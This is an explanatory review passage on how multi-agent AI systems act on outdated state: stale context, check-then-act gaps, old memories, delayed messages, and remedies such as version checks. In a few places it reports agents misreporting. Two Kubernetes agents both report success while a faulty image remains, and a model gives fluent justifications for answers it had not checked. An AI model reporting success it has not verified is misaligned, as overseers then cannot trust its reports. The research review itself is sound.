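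Those calls would have helped only if they had included the crew's position and route. The superintendent was still calm at 16:37, when he spoke to the supervising aircraft about where to drop fire retardant, and a call saying only "we're fine" would have reassured everyone. Regular calls from every crew would also have added traffic to crowded channels. None of the experiments in these studies measures whether the benefit outweighs the added traffic.

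The firefighters' pocket guide tells them to ask if they don't know something. The first Yarnell team proposed changing this to "Ask questions until you know and you are sure you understand." The existing rule couldn't have helped the Blue Ridge leader, because he thought he knew where the crew was going. The new wording might not have helped either, since he had asked twice and was sure he understood.

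## How do AI agents come to act on outdated state?

The managers at Yarnell Hill relied on the crew's last clear report, which was out of date once the crew had moved. Language-model agents make the same mistake for two main reasons. Sometimes a value changes after the agent reads it, and nothing in the agent's context shows the change. Sometimes the agent has newer evidence but still follows an old memory.

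### What an agent has read stays in its context

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains an online shop. The agent reads in a settings file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without telling the agent. It later decides that an order of 60 does not ship free, because its context still contains the old threshold.

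*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a value a "fixed premise". Most agent software adds to the context and never rewrites it, which lets the model reuse its earlier computation.

The longer an agent reasons before acting, the more likely its information is to be outdated. According to *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model reasons for seconds or minutes, while its tools finish in milliseconds. Suppose other agents edit a file at random, once every ten minutes on average. If an ordinary program reads the file and acts ten milliseconds later, the chance that the file has changed in between is about 1 in 60,000. If an agent reasons for a minute before acting, the chance is about 10 per cent. If the agent depends on ten such files, the chance that at least one has changed is about 63 per cent.

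Many of those changes will be harmless. If a colleague adds a line to a log file, the agent's plan is probably still sound. But if one agent writes code that calls a shared function while another renames that function, the finished program doesn't work, even though each agent did its own job correctly.

### Two agents and a faulty image

Lyu and colleagues recorded such a case on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of computers. A Kubernetes *deployment* specifies which program to run and how many copies, and an *image* is the packaged software that each copy runs. A faulty update had left three deployments with the wrong image, including the one for a service called geo. Agent A had to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B had to prepare a *canary* for geo, which is a trial deployment that would later take a small share of live traffic. The canary had to use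 the same image as geo.

| Time | What happened | What became outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 seconds | Agent A lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image | |
| 4.5 seconds | Agent B reads which image geo uses | |
| 6.1 seconds | Agent B creates the canary with the same faulty image | Agent A's list, which doesn't include the canary |
| 8.2 seconds | Agent A repairs the three deployments on its list | Agent B's record of geo's image |

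Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. It had no running copies yet, so it triggered no alerts. The fault would have been noticed only at the next release, when the canary began receiving live traffic.

If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the right image. Agent B would have copied the repaired image if it had gone second, and agent A would have repaired the canary along with the other three faulty deployments if A had gone second.

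Agent A acted on outdated information, because the canary had appeared 2.1 seconds before agent A made its repairs. Agent B's information was still correct when it created the canary, since geo had the faulty image at that moment. Agent A could have corrected its mistake when its closing check listed the canary, but it judged the canary to be outside the incident it was fixing. An agent can therefore read the current state and still fail to see that its task has grown.

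This was a single run on a task adapted from the AIOpsLab benchmark. It shows that the fault can happen on a real system, but not that it happens often.

### A correction that arrives too late

Yang and colleagues describe a related failure, the *stale correction*. In their hypothetical example, one agent sends a plan to the others and a second agent sends a correction, but the correction reaches a third agent after it has begun to carry out the original plan. This could happen in any group that exchanges plans by message.

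The third agent acts on outdated state because a message is late, so faster delivery would help. Faster delivery would not have helped the canary in the Kubernetes case, because the agents there weren't exchanging messages.

An agent may act on outdated information even when messages are delivered instantly. Suppose the third agent's software adds new messages to the context only between model calls. If the model reasons for a minute and the correction arrives after one second, the model doesn't see it for another 59 seconds. By then it has already chosen its next action from the old plan.

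### How often do agents recover without help?

Liu and colleagues measured what happens when a file changes just after an agent reads it. Their benchmark, ConcordBench, has 40 questions that the agent must answer by combining facts from several files. Before each run, the software replaces one or more of the facts with plausible false ones. As soon as the agent has read a false version, the software restores the true one, so the agent's context holds a false fact that is no longer in the file.

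The researchers compared agents that got no notice of the change, agents that got an alert naming the changed file, and agents that had to look at a before-and-after comparison before answering. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Files never changed | Changed, no notice | Changed, with an alert | Changed, with a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
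| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 20 | 26 | 36 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 | 15 | 23 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 24 | 31 | 38 |

All three models could answer every question when the files stayed the same, so the changes caused the errors. The agents had no reason to think that anything had changed, so the low scores in the second column aren't evidence that the models reasoned badly.

The alerts are more revealing. GLM 5.2 answered 17 of 18 questions correctly when it read a file again after an alert, but only 6 of 22 when it didn't. An alert tells an agent that its information is old without supplying the new value, so the agent has to go back and look. (The model itself decided when to reread, so harder questions may account for part of the difference.)

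The benchmark covers only 40 questions and local files, and it always makes the change at the worst moment. It may also be too easy, because the true facts are general knowledge, unlike a shop's shipping threshold, so a model may sometimes answer correctly without rereading the file.

### Between the check and the action

An agent often checks something and then acts on the result. For example, it may find a free hour in a calendar and then book a meeting. The calendar may change between the two steps, either by accident or because an attacker changes it. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem.

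Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, which they named TOCTOU-Bench. They checked the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand. In 56 tasks, an early step read something and a later step assumed that it hadn't changed, so a change between the two steps could cause an error.

They then tested three defences on agents that used GPT-4o, an older model:

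- *Rewriting the user's request* to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53.
- *Monitoring the agent's tool calls* for risky pairs detected 25 per cent of the gaps in the benchmark's own solutions and 14 per cent of those in the agent's plans.
- *Fusing two tools into one*, so that the check and the action run together, shortened the average gap in the messaging tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

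With all three in place, the share of completed runs with a gap fell from 12 to 8 per cent, a difference of about three tasks.

The monitor did poorly because it judged each pair of tools from their descriptions alone, while the risk of reading a calendar and then creating an event, for example, depends on what the user wants. Fusing relies on the monitor to choose the pairs, so any gap the monitor misses stays open. A fused tool also acts before the model can consider the result of the check, so it suits a fixed rule such as "book the room if it is free" better than a decision that needs judgement.

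### When the newer evidence is already there

In ConcordBench, an agent that got no notice had no evidence of the change. The agents in Chao and colleagues' benchmark, STALE, do have it. Each of its 400 scenarios hides two remarks by a user in a long record of conversations, and the later remark implies that the earlier one no longer holds. In the example of the cyclist with a broken leg, the benchmark asks three kinds of question:

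- a *direct question*, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a *loaded question*, which wrongly assumes that the user still does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for a bike ridden every day;
- an *ordinary request*, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 per cent of all questions correctly. In the table, the first percentage in each cell is for scenarios where both remarks concern the same fact, such as the city a user lives in. The second is for scenarios where a change in one fact affects another, such as when a broken leg affects a commute.

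| Model | Direct question | Loaded question | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified the old fact as outdated when asked directly, but it answered most loaded questions as if the fact were still true. This matters because people often build assumptions into their requests, and a user who has forgotten an old arrangement may need the correction most.

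These scores probably overstate how often an assistant would fail in daily use, because the researchers had a language model write conflicts that would be hard to spot, and then had experts check them. Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to infer that the user has moved, though the user might be on holiday. Another language model marked the answers. Its marks matched those of human markers 95.8 per cent of the time, but it came from the same Gemini family as the top-scoring model, which could have raised that model's score slightly.

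### Noticing an old memory may not change what an agent does

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tests agents on SpatialSTALE, a benchmark in which an agent crosses a frozen lake of 64 squares and stepping into a hole ends the run. The agent has written notes recording whether each square was safe. Some squares then change from ice to holes or from holes to ice. At every step, the agent also gets a complete and correct list of what is on each square now.

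The researchers first asked the models which notes were out of date. When the current map was in text, the four more capable models averaged above 0.88 on F1, a score that reaches 1 only if a model flags every outdated note and no others.

The models then had to cross the lake. The table shows how often they died on maps where clusters of squares, about 14 per cent of the total, had changed. Each figure comes from 250 runs.

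| Model | No notes | All the old notes | Notes after the model removed those it judged outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o identified nearly all the outdated notes when that was its only task. When it had to choose a route with the same notes in its context, it died in almost three quarters of its runs. It died after 8.5 steps on average, while a successful crossing took about 14.5, which suggests that it followed the old notes straight into holes.

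Most, but not all, of the extra deaths disappeared when the outdated notes were removed first. GPT-4o did no better when the researchers removed exactly the right notes. Sun and Zhang conclude that the remaining problem is how the agent chooses its moves. The first column supports this, since GPT-4o walked into holes in 28 per cent of runs when it had a correct map and no notes.

Comparing the agent with and without notes understates how useful memory would be in real life. The agent could always see the whole lake, so the notes could never add anything useful. A robot that can see only the next few metres may do better with a map that is 86 per cent right than with no map.

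Some models found the same lake much harder when the current map was a picture. Qwen3.6-Plus still averaged 0.887 at identifying outdated notes, but GLM-5.1 scored only 0.067. When a note marked a square as safe, GLM-5.1 called the note outdated 5.0 per cent of the time if the square was safe and 4.5 per cent of the time if it was a hole, so its answers hardly depended on the picture. It still gave fluent reasons for them, which shows that a confident explanation doesn't prove an agent has checked the current map.

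### Which version looks current?

An agent with two conflicting statements needs a way to tell which is newer. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, studied this with four sizes of the Qwen3 model. In one of their 150 test scenarios with such a conflict, a calendar gives Room B for a meeting and an old note gives Room A. The correct answer is always the calendar's. The researchers put the calendar entry in the prompt as text, so the models didn't have to look anything up.

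They then made the note look more and more current, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. The sizes in the table are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

| Model size | Follows a plain old note | Follows a note made to look as current as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
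| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The larger models ignored the plain note but were the most easily misled by the disguised one. A date one day later than the calendar's was enough, and a bigger difference had little further effect. The larger models also read the dates more accurately, so they were probably misled because they understood the dates and trusted them.

Whether this is a mistake is debatable. In most situations, a later report should replace an earlier one, and a note written after the calendar entry might record a last-minute change of room. The models were wrong because the experimenters had decided that the calendar was authoritative. In practice, the danger is that a date could be misleading, for example if software copies an old note and stamps it with the time of copying. The pilots whose weather images showed the wrong age had the same problem.

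The effect also occurs with documents. The three smaller models relied on the same wrong statement more when it was presented as a document than as a memory. All four models are very small by current standards, so the study doesn't show how the largest models would behave.

An agent's memory can return an outdated fact even when it also holds the newer one. Many memory systems search by similarity and return the stored statements closest in meaning to the question. A memory might contain both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and the later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", which match a question about Sagan's current team about equally well. For *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) collected 892 facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for, and used 468 of them in the final tests. In those tests, similarity search put an outdated statement first 53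 per cent of the time.

Putting the newest statement first didn't solve the problem. Murshed compared two memories. For each question, both returned the same statement first, and it was the current one 98.9 per cent of the time. One memory also returned the old versions below it, while the other had deleted them. Two language models answered the questions from what each memory returned.

| Model that answers | Old versions deleted, no dates | Old versions included, no dates | Old versions included, with dates |
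|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

Without dates, neither model had a sound basis for choosing between the versions. Qwen2.5 scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, apparently because of the order of the statements. In a related test, a memory that listed the newer of its two best matches first scored 22.9 points below plain similarity search. When Murshed reversed the order of the same statements, the memory scored 13.9 points above the search.

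The date of each statement can matter as much as the skill of the model reading it. Adding correct dates nearly eliminated the errors in StaleBench, and misleading dates caused such errors in Hu and Ramachandran's experiment.

### Corrections that never take effect

Some memory systems record that a fact has changed but then fail to use the correction. Murshed tested Graphiti, a system that marks old facts as invalid when new ones contradict them. It did this for 157 of 179 changes, but its default search ignored the marks and returned the current fact first for only 34.7 per cent of questions. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the figure rose to 83.3 per cent. The test covered only 150 facts.

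Chao and colleagues found a different failure in LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. When a new remark contradicted an old memory, that memory was among the three closest matches in 60.5 per cent of cases. LightMem flagged only 3.3 per cent of those old memories as needing an update, so it usually kept both the old and new versions.

LightMem later retrieved the new remark for 77.5 per cent of the direct questions, but still answered 56.1 per cent of those incorrectly. For the loaded questions, it was wrong 99 per cent of the time. Better search alone wouldn't have corrected these answers. But LightMem used the small model GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might have made better use of the same evidence.

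### How common is this in practice?

All these experiments create outdated information on purpose. They measure how agents cope with it, not how often they meet it.

The most quoted figure comes from MAST, a 2025 study of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues. Yang and colleagues cite it for the claim that "inter-agent misalignment" accounts for 36.9 per cent of failures. They trace those failures to stale reads and inconsistent state, which is their own diagnosis rather than a finding of MAST. They use it to support their argument that designers should treat many coordination failures as problems of shared, changing data.

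Their reading is plausible for some of the failures. Lyu and colleagues also cite an audit of more than 200 runs that attributes over a third of failures to inter-agent misalignment, and they include in that category agents that act on the same resource unaware of each other. But misalignment can also occur when one agent misunderstands a request or ignores good advice, and fresher data would not help with either. The 36.9 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many failures stale reads cause, and it is a share of failures, not of all runs. Yang and colleagues limit their argument to agents that share data that can change while the agents reason.

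Reports from software developers are no more precise. Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 open-source projects and kept the 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. The most common type of problem was "orchestration and execution", and the most frequent causes were problems with workflow, tool integration and memory. These categories are too broad to separate out problems caused by outdated information. For example, one "orchestration and execution" report concerned a manager agent that sent data in the wrong format.

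Problem reports also omit failures that nobody notices. In the Kubernetes case, both agents reported success and no alarm went off, so nobody would have had reason to file a report until the canary received live traffic. A count based on such reports is likely to be too low, by an unknown amount.

A rough estimate of how often agents act on outdated state would need three numbers: how often they rely on something that could change, how often it changes before they act, and how often they fail to notice. TOCTOU-Bench suggests that the opportunity is common, since 56 of its 66 tasks had a gap between checking something and acting on it. In ConcordBench, agents that got no notice of a change answered 40 to 62.5 per cent of the questions wrongly. None of these studies measures how often things change in ordinary use, which varies enormously. If people edit a calendar once an hour on average,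 it will change during about one in 2,100 gaps of 1.7 seconds, unless an attacker picks the moment. The risk is much higher for an agent that works for hours in a code repository alongside several others, or for an assistant that relies on what a user told it last year.

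## How much do AI teams lose when messages are late or missing?

Stale reads and old memories can mislead agents even when no message is lost. Other researchers have delayed or dropped messages between agents and measured how much worse the team did. Performance losses ranged from none to almost total, depending largely on whether an agent could get the same information another way.

### Four scripted agents on a grid

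Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, simulated four agents on a grid of 20 by 20 squares and gave them three tasks:

- *Navigation*: each agent has 50 steps to visit three waypoints, and a coordinator sends it its current waypoint at every step.
- *Search*: the coordinator sends the agents to different zones to look for 20 hidden targets.
- *Perception*: each agent sees a quarter of the grid, and the team combines the agents' reports into one map of 30 objects.

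They then impaired the messages in six ways, each at 11 levels of severity (including none), with 30 episodes per condition. The table shows how five of these impairments affected navigation at their most severe. It omits the sixth, false sensor readings, because it involves wrong information rather than late or missing messages.

| Impairment | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|
| None | 96.7% |
| Messages 500 milliseconds late, or 10 to 15 steps | 65.8% |
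| Agents' clocks up to 10 steps out | 52.2% |
| 80% of messages lost | 10.0% |
| No bandwidth | 3.6% |
| Stale memory, not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% |

These drops are so large partly because the agents follow fixed rules, know nothing about their waypoints except what the coordinator sends, and walk at random when they receive no messages. Random walking reaches 3.6 per cent of waypoints, so any fault that stops every message must lower the score to about that level.

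The agents also seem to forget the last waypoint they received. A waypoint changes only when the agent reaches it, so an agent that remembered it could keep heading there and lose time only while waiting for the next one. With 80 per cent of messages lost, it would miss four on average before one arrived, or about 12 of its 50 steps over three waypoints. That delay should not reduce its score to 10 per cent. A score that low looks more like the result of agents wandering whenever a message is missing.

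Sending each message twice helped. If losses are independent, both copies are lost 64 per cent of the time when the loss rate is 80 per cent, and 16 per cent of the time when it is 40 per cent.

| Waypoints reached | No loss | 40% loss | 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, independent losses | 96.7% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Two copies, independent losses | 96.7% | 86.1% | 21.9% |
| One copy, losses in bursts | 96.7% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
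| Two copies, losses in bursts | 96.7% | 68.3% | 17.5% |
| Two half-length copies, independent losses | 34.2% | 31.9% | 11.4% |

The second copy was less useful when losses came in bursts, because one burst often destroyed both copies. Sending it also doubled the traffic. When Bansal and Gangwani allowed no extra bandwidth, each copy had to leave out half the grid, and agents missed many of their waypoints even on a perfect link.

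In the perception task, lost messages did no harm, but outdated ones cut the team's F1 score, which falls with both missed and false objects, from 95.8 to 14.0 out of 100. The software combines reports by taking the highest value that any agent gives for each square, so the other reports still count when one is missing. But if an outdated report shows an object where there is none, the false object stays on the map because no other report can lower the value.

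Neither result is strong evidence about real perception systems. The agents scored 95.8 without any messages, so losing messages could not lower their score. With outdated information, the score was 14.0 whether it was 4 or 20 steps old, the same as a team would get by reporting an object in all 400 squares. Any staleness in this simulation seems to fill the whole map with false objects. An old report from a real car would more likely place each object slightly away from its current position.

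Results from search are a better sign that outdated information can be worse than none. With good messages, agents found 26.8 per cent of the targets. They found 20.7 per cent with no messages and about 8.7 per cent with stale memory.

### Learning which late messages to use

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. What it learns is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, used it to train agents to weigh a late message's benefit against its harm. Their method, CDCMA, gives each message the score

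gain − λ × cost.

The score is how much more reward the agent can expect with the late message than with no message, minus a penalty weighted by λ. The penalty is how far the agent's action probabilities differ from those it would have with an up-to-date message. That message is available only during training, so afterwards each agent predicts the score and asks a teammate for a message only if the prediction is positive. The message includes a forecast of what the teammate will observe over the next few steps, so it is less out of date on arrival.

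Gao and colleagues tested this on two movement tasks and two combat maps from the computer game StarCraft, with random delays of one to five steps. CDCMA had the best average result on every task at all four levels of delay. From the easiest level to the hardest, its win rate fell from 92 to 73 per cent on one map, while the best competing method's fell from 66 to 45 per cent. On the other map, CDCMA's win rate fell from 88 to 63 per cent and the best competing method's from 63 to 49 per cent.

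On the second map, CDCMA lost more from harder delays than its rival did. It already led at the easiest level, so the combat results don't show that it copes better as delays get worse. In the movement tasks, its lead over the best rival grew with the delay, which does support that claim.

On the combat map where the researchers tested the cost term, leaving it out gave worse results, as did weighting it too heavily. It is puzzling that including the term helps. An agent deciding whether to use a late message can't choose the fresh one instead, so only the comparison with no message should matter. One possible reason is that the gain is a learned estimate and may be too high for old messages.

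In a test that removed one component at a time, removing the forecasts hurt performance most. But in another task, forecasting further ahead than the longest possible delay made performance worse, because the prediction errors added up.

The method has not been tested on lost messages. Every message in the experiments eventually arrived, no delay exceeded five steps, and requests for messages were instantaneous.

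### Adding a filter to a trained policy

Retraining a policy for every kind of delay takes a lot of resources, and sometimes the owner of a robot can't change its controller at all. In *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) leave the policy unchanged and correct its input. Their program continually estimates each teammate's state with a Kalman filter in which a small neural network predicts the next state. The network learns how teammates move by training on recordings made without delays.

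When a report arrives, the program uses it to correct the estimate for the moment the report describes, then predicts forward to the present. The policy receives this estimate instead of the old report and does not need retraining.

The filter helped in six simulated environments, most clearly with a two-legged walker whose joints are controlled by several agents. The walker collapsed after even the smallest delay without the filter, which let it keep walking over a much wider range of delays. A simpler filter that assumed steady motion failed on the walker, but did as well as the neural-network filter in a task where the objects moved simply. In two other tasks, the results were similar to those of a method that trains the policy to handle delay.

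Prediction was hardest in the two tasks where agents had to anticipate each other's decisions rather than physical movements. This could be a serious problem for teams whose members often change their plans.

The filter also updates its variance as if *a* in the Kalman equations were 1, even though it predicts the state with the neural network. This can badly understate the error for an unstable system such as a walker. Mednikov and Gal don't claim that the filter is optimal. They assume that each agent knows its own state perfectly, so reports concern only teammates, and that reports carry time stamps and arrive in order from each sender.

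### Avoiding collisions with the radio off

A robot that loses contact for a moment can also continue with the plan it made when it last heard from the others. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026) builds this into a policy for robots crossing one another's paths. Each robot sees its own goal and its nearest neighbour, and gets information about the rest from messages. At every step it plans a short series of moves, makes the first one, and keeps the others as a starting point for the next plan. If no message arrives, it uses the remaining moves, which it can adjust to what it sees.

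Four robots that exchanged messages reached their goals without collision in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for a version without communication. A simpler policy that imitated an expert, also without messages, succeeded in 62 per cent of cases, so the 31 per cent figure understates what a team can do without communication.

The researchers then switched off communication for part of each episode, although they had trained the policy without interruptions. In their examples, every robot reached its goal when communication was off 75 per cent of the time, but only one did when it was off 95 per cent of the time. Over 50 random starting arrangements at each level, success declined gradually as communication became rarer.

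The significance of the 75 per cent figure depends on how long the gaps are. If the silent steps are scattered at random, a robot misses an average of three messages in a row, so its last plan is still fairly recent. At 95 per cent, the average rises to 19. A single outage lasting three quarters of the episode would be a much harder test. The researchers also tried the policy on four real robots, which swapped places, but don't report interrupting the messages in that trial.

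### A direct test with language models

None of these agents uses a language model. A language-model agent can remember an address, notice that an answer is missing and ask again, so we can't predict from the scores above how a team of such agents would do. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such teams directly in more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, including using an online shop, repairing software and doing office work.

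They arranged the agents in three ways:

- *Sequential*: a planner instructs a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a final decision-maker.
- *Hierarchical*: a supervisor instructs the worker and judges the evidence itself.
- *Flat*: the sequential arrangement, plus a direct path that takes the worker's evidence to the decision-maker.

In the main experiment, the researchers either blocked the request to the worker or interfered with the evidence the worker sent on. The evidence could fail to arrive, miss its deadline, lose part of its content, contain errors, or be replaced by an old message. Under these faults, flat teams succeeded in 53.0 per cent of runs, sequential teams in 3.3 per cent and hierarchical teams in 3.2 per cent. Replacing the language model made at most 4.5 per cent of the failed runs succeed in a matched comparison, while changing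 to the flat arrangement made 19 to 27 per cent succeed.

Where the loss occurred mattered as much as the arrangement. The next table shows success rates for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on website administration tasks, including only those the team completed when no message was lost.

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the worker | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
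| Result of looking something up | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Worker's evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker looks things up repeatedly, so it can often get a lost result again. Among 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost a result, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 received no later table, and all of them failed. Once the worker had finished and passed on its evidence, no agent looked anything up again. In three of the other four groups of tasks, no team recovered from losing a request or a result.

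Two arrangements failed in almost every run, but a run could count as a failure even when the team's answer was right, if the supporting evidence had not reached the agent that needed it. One team gave the expected answer about a discussion forum, but its run failed because three pieces of evidence were missing. The flat teams' advantage also came partly from the experiment's design. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence, and the flat teams' extra path carried a copy made before the fault. When the researchers damaged every path in a follow-up test, flat teams failed too.

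When the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, every failure with complete records gave an immediate sign of trouble. But 76 per cent of failures gave no such sign when part of the evidence was missing from a message that otherwise looked normal, and 10 per cent gave none when an old message replaced the new one.

These rates describe what happens after a fault reaches a team, not how often faults reach teams in deployed systems. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network itself, and 36 per cent of those runs showed no recorded effect on the messages the agents used. If a run depends on ten messages and one in a thousand never arrives, about 1 per cent of runs would lose a message. Even if every loss made the run fail, the failure rate would rise by only about one percentage point. A link that stays down for an hour would be far worse, but the study did not test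 long outages. It also covered only one software framework and three models, the largest of which is not among today's strongest.

### Late messages cost time, and missing ones can help

A late message can slow a team without changing its answer. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment with ChatDev, a team of agents that designs, writes and tests software. Delaying a single message by one second lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average. The median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs must have raised the average. Some of the increase may be due to chance, since language-model agents can take different routes through the same task. In a simple team of a planner and a coder, the same delay added about 1.3 seconds.

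Slow teammates can also hold up everyone who depends on them. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a team of four Claude agents in which one fell behind. For 13 rounds in a row, another agent sent the same message saying it was still blocked. In another run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same task in the first round because each chose before it could see the others' choices.

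Losing a message sometimes helps. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) compared agents that received a teammate's recommendation with agents that received nothing or a neutral substitute. Withholding or delaying the recommendation reduced rule violations on optional tasks. An agent is less likely to do something unsafe if it never receives a teammate's recommendation to do it.

### Delay between agents with their own goals

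Delay can also change how agents treat each other. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each agent earned 3 points if both cooperated, 1 if both betrayed each other, and 5 if it betrayed an agent that cooperated. The agents could change their choice every second for a minute, but each change took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds.

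Cooperation was highest without delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues explain this by the timing of retaliation. Without delay, an agent has little reason to defect because it can expect immediate punishment. With a moderate delay, it gains for several seconds before its partner retaliates, and the two then take turns exploiting each other. With a long delay, each round of revenge takes longer, so there are fewer rounds. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent noted that its partner had not retaliated, took this as a sign of patience, and defected again.

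The researchers also built a simple model without language models. Its players usually copied the other player's last move, and when they didn't, they were more likely to defect the longer the delay. The model produced a similar fall and recovery, so the researchers' explanation could account for the pattern, but this doesn't show that the language models behaved this way for that reason.

The experiment's design may partly explain the recovery. Each agent saw a record of only the last 15 seconds of changes. With a 20-second delay, an agent's own defection had left its record by the time its partner's retaliation appeared, so the agent could not see what had provoked it. A one-minute game also allows only two or three exchanges at that delay. Cooperation might not recover in a longer game or with a longer record.

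The experiment used two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with ten trials for each delay. Both agents always had the same very agreeable, careless and anxious personality. This probably affected the result, because agreeable agents often went back to cooperating soon after defecting. Each agent also had instructions to maximise its own reward. Agents that share a reward would gain nothing by exploiting one another, so the result applies more to agents working for different owners, such as two companies' delivery robots at a crossing, than to a team with a common goal.

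## What keeps AI agents working together from acting on outdated state?

Agents that share a goal can still spoil one another's work. The two agents on Kubernetes left a faulty image in a trial deployment even though no messages were lost. Designers can make an agent check the current state again before it acts, or control how agents change shared resources. They must also decide how long an agent may continue when someone wants it to stop but can't reach it.

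### Checking the version before writing

Software can record which version of a file an agent has read and reject the agent's edit if the file has changed since. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes an editing tool that does this with a fingerprint of the file's contents. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the tool returns an error with the times of the last read and the change, and an instruction to read the file again.

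This protects the file the agent is editing, but not the other files it relied on. In the earlier example of a renamed function, the file that calls it hasn't changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with STORM, a system that checks every file the agent has read. If any has changed, STORM refuses the write and returns the target file's current contents, any changes to it, and a list of the other outdated files. It then briefly reserves the target file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

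They tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 software projects that agents have to complete. A manager divided each project among up to four coding agents. In each table cell, the first percentage is the average share of tests passed per project. The second is the share of all tests passed, which gives large projects more weight.

| Model | Single agent | Team with separate copies, merged later | Team with version checks |
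|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% / 20.7% | 63.8% / 24.6% | 82.5% / 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% / 34.0% | 57.4% / 16.7% | 70.5% / 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% / 26.8% | 44.0% / 18.5% | 63.2% / 32.3% |

Version checks beat separate copies with every model and on both measures. The team's advantage over a single agent is less clear. With Qwen and DeepSeek, the single agent had the higher average per project, and the team led only on the measure that favours large projects. The team also did much more work. Each coding agent could take 80 steps, while the single agent could take 100, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the team cost about $292, compared with about $66 for the single agent. STORM's agents also left comments in the code to explain their intentions, so the version check may not account for the whole gain.

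Only some coding tools have such a check. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three and found that only Claude Code's editing tool refused a write based on an outdated read. The editing tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the change made since that read, and all three products overwrote it when the agent wrote through the command line. Yet when real models ran the tools, the change survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model reread the file or only added to it. An agent about to edit a file has a reason to open it again, whereas the agents in ConcordBench only had to answer questions and often relied on the outdated version.

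A version check treats important and harmless changes alike. In the earlier example, an agent that relied on ten files had a 63 per cent chance that at least one would change during a minute of reasoning. STORM would then reject the write even if the only change was a spelling correction.

Checks made when an agent writes to the shared record also miss agents that only read it. In an experiment in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a ticket and then rewrote it. A second agent read the first version, decided what to do and told another agent. The second agent never wrote to the shared record, so the software never checked what it had read. This happened in 3 per cent of the sessions with a read-only agent.

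### Showing the current value

An agent may have no reason to reopen a page that has changed since it last looked. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built simulated office applications in which a value changes after the agent has seen it. In one task, the agent uses emails, a calendar and a booking portal to choose a clinic appointment, and a session's location changes before the agent confirms its choice. At the confirmation step, the portal shows either nothing extra, a reminder with a link to the session's page, or the same reminder and link plus the current location.

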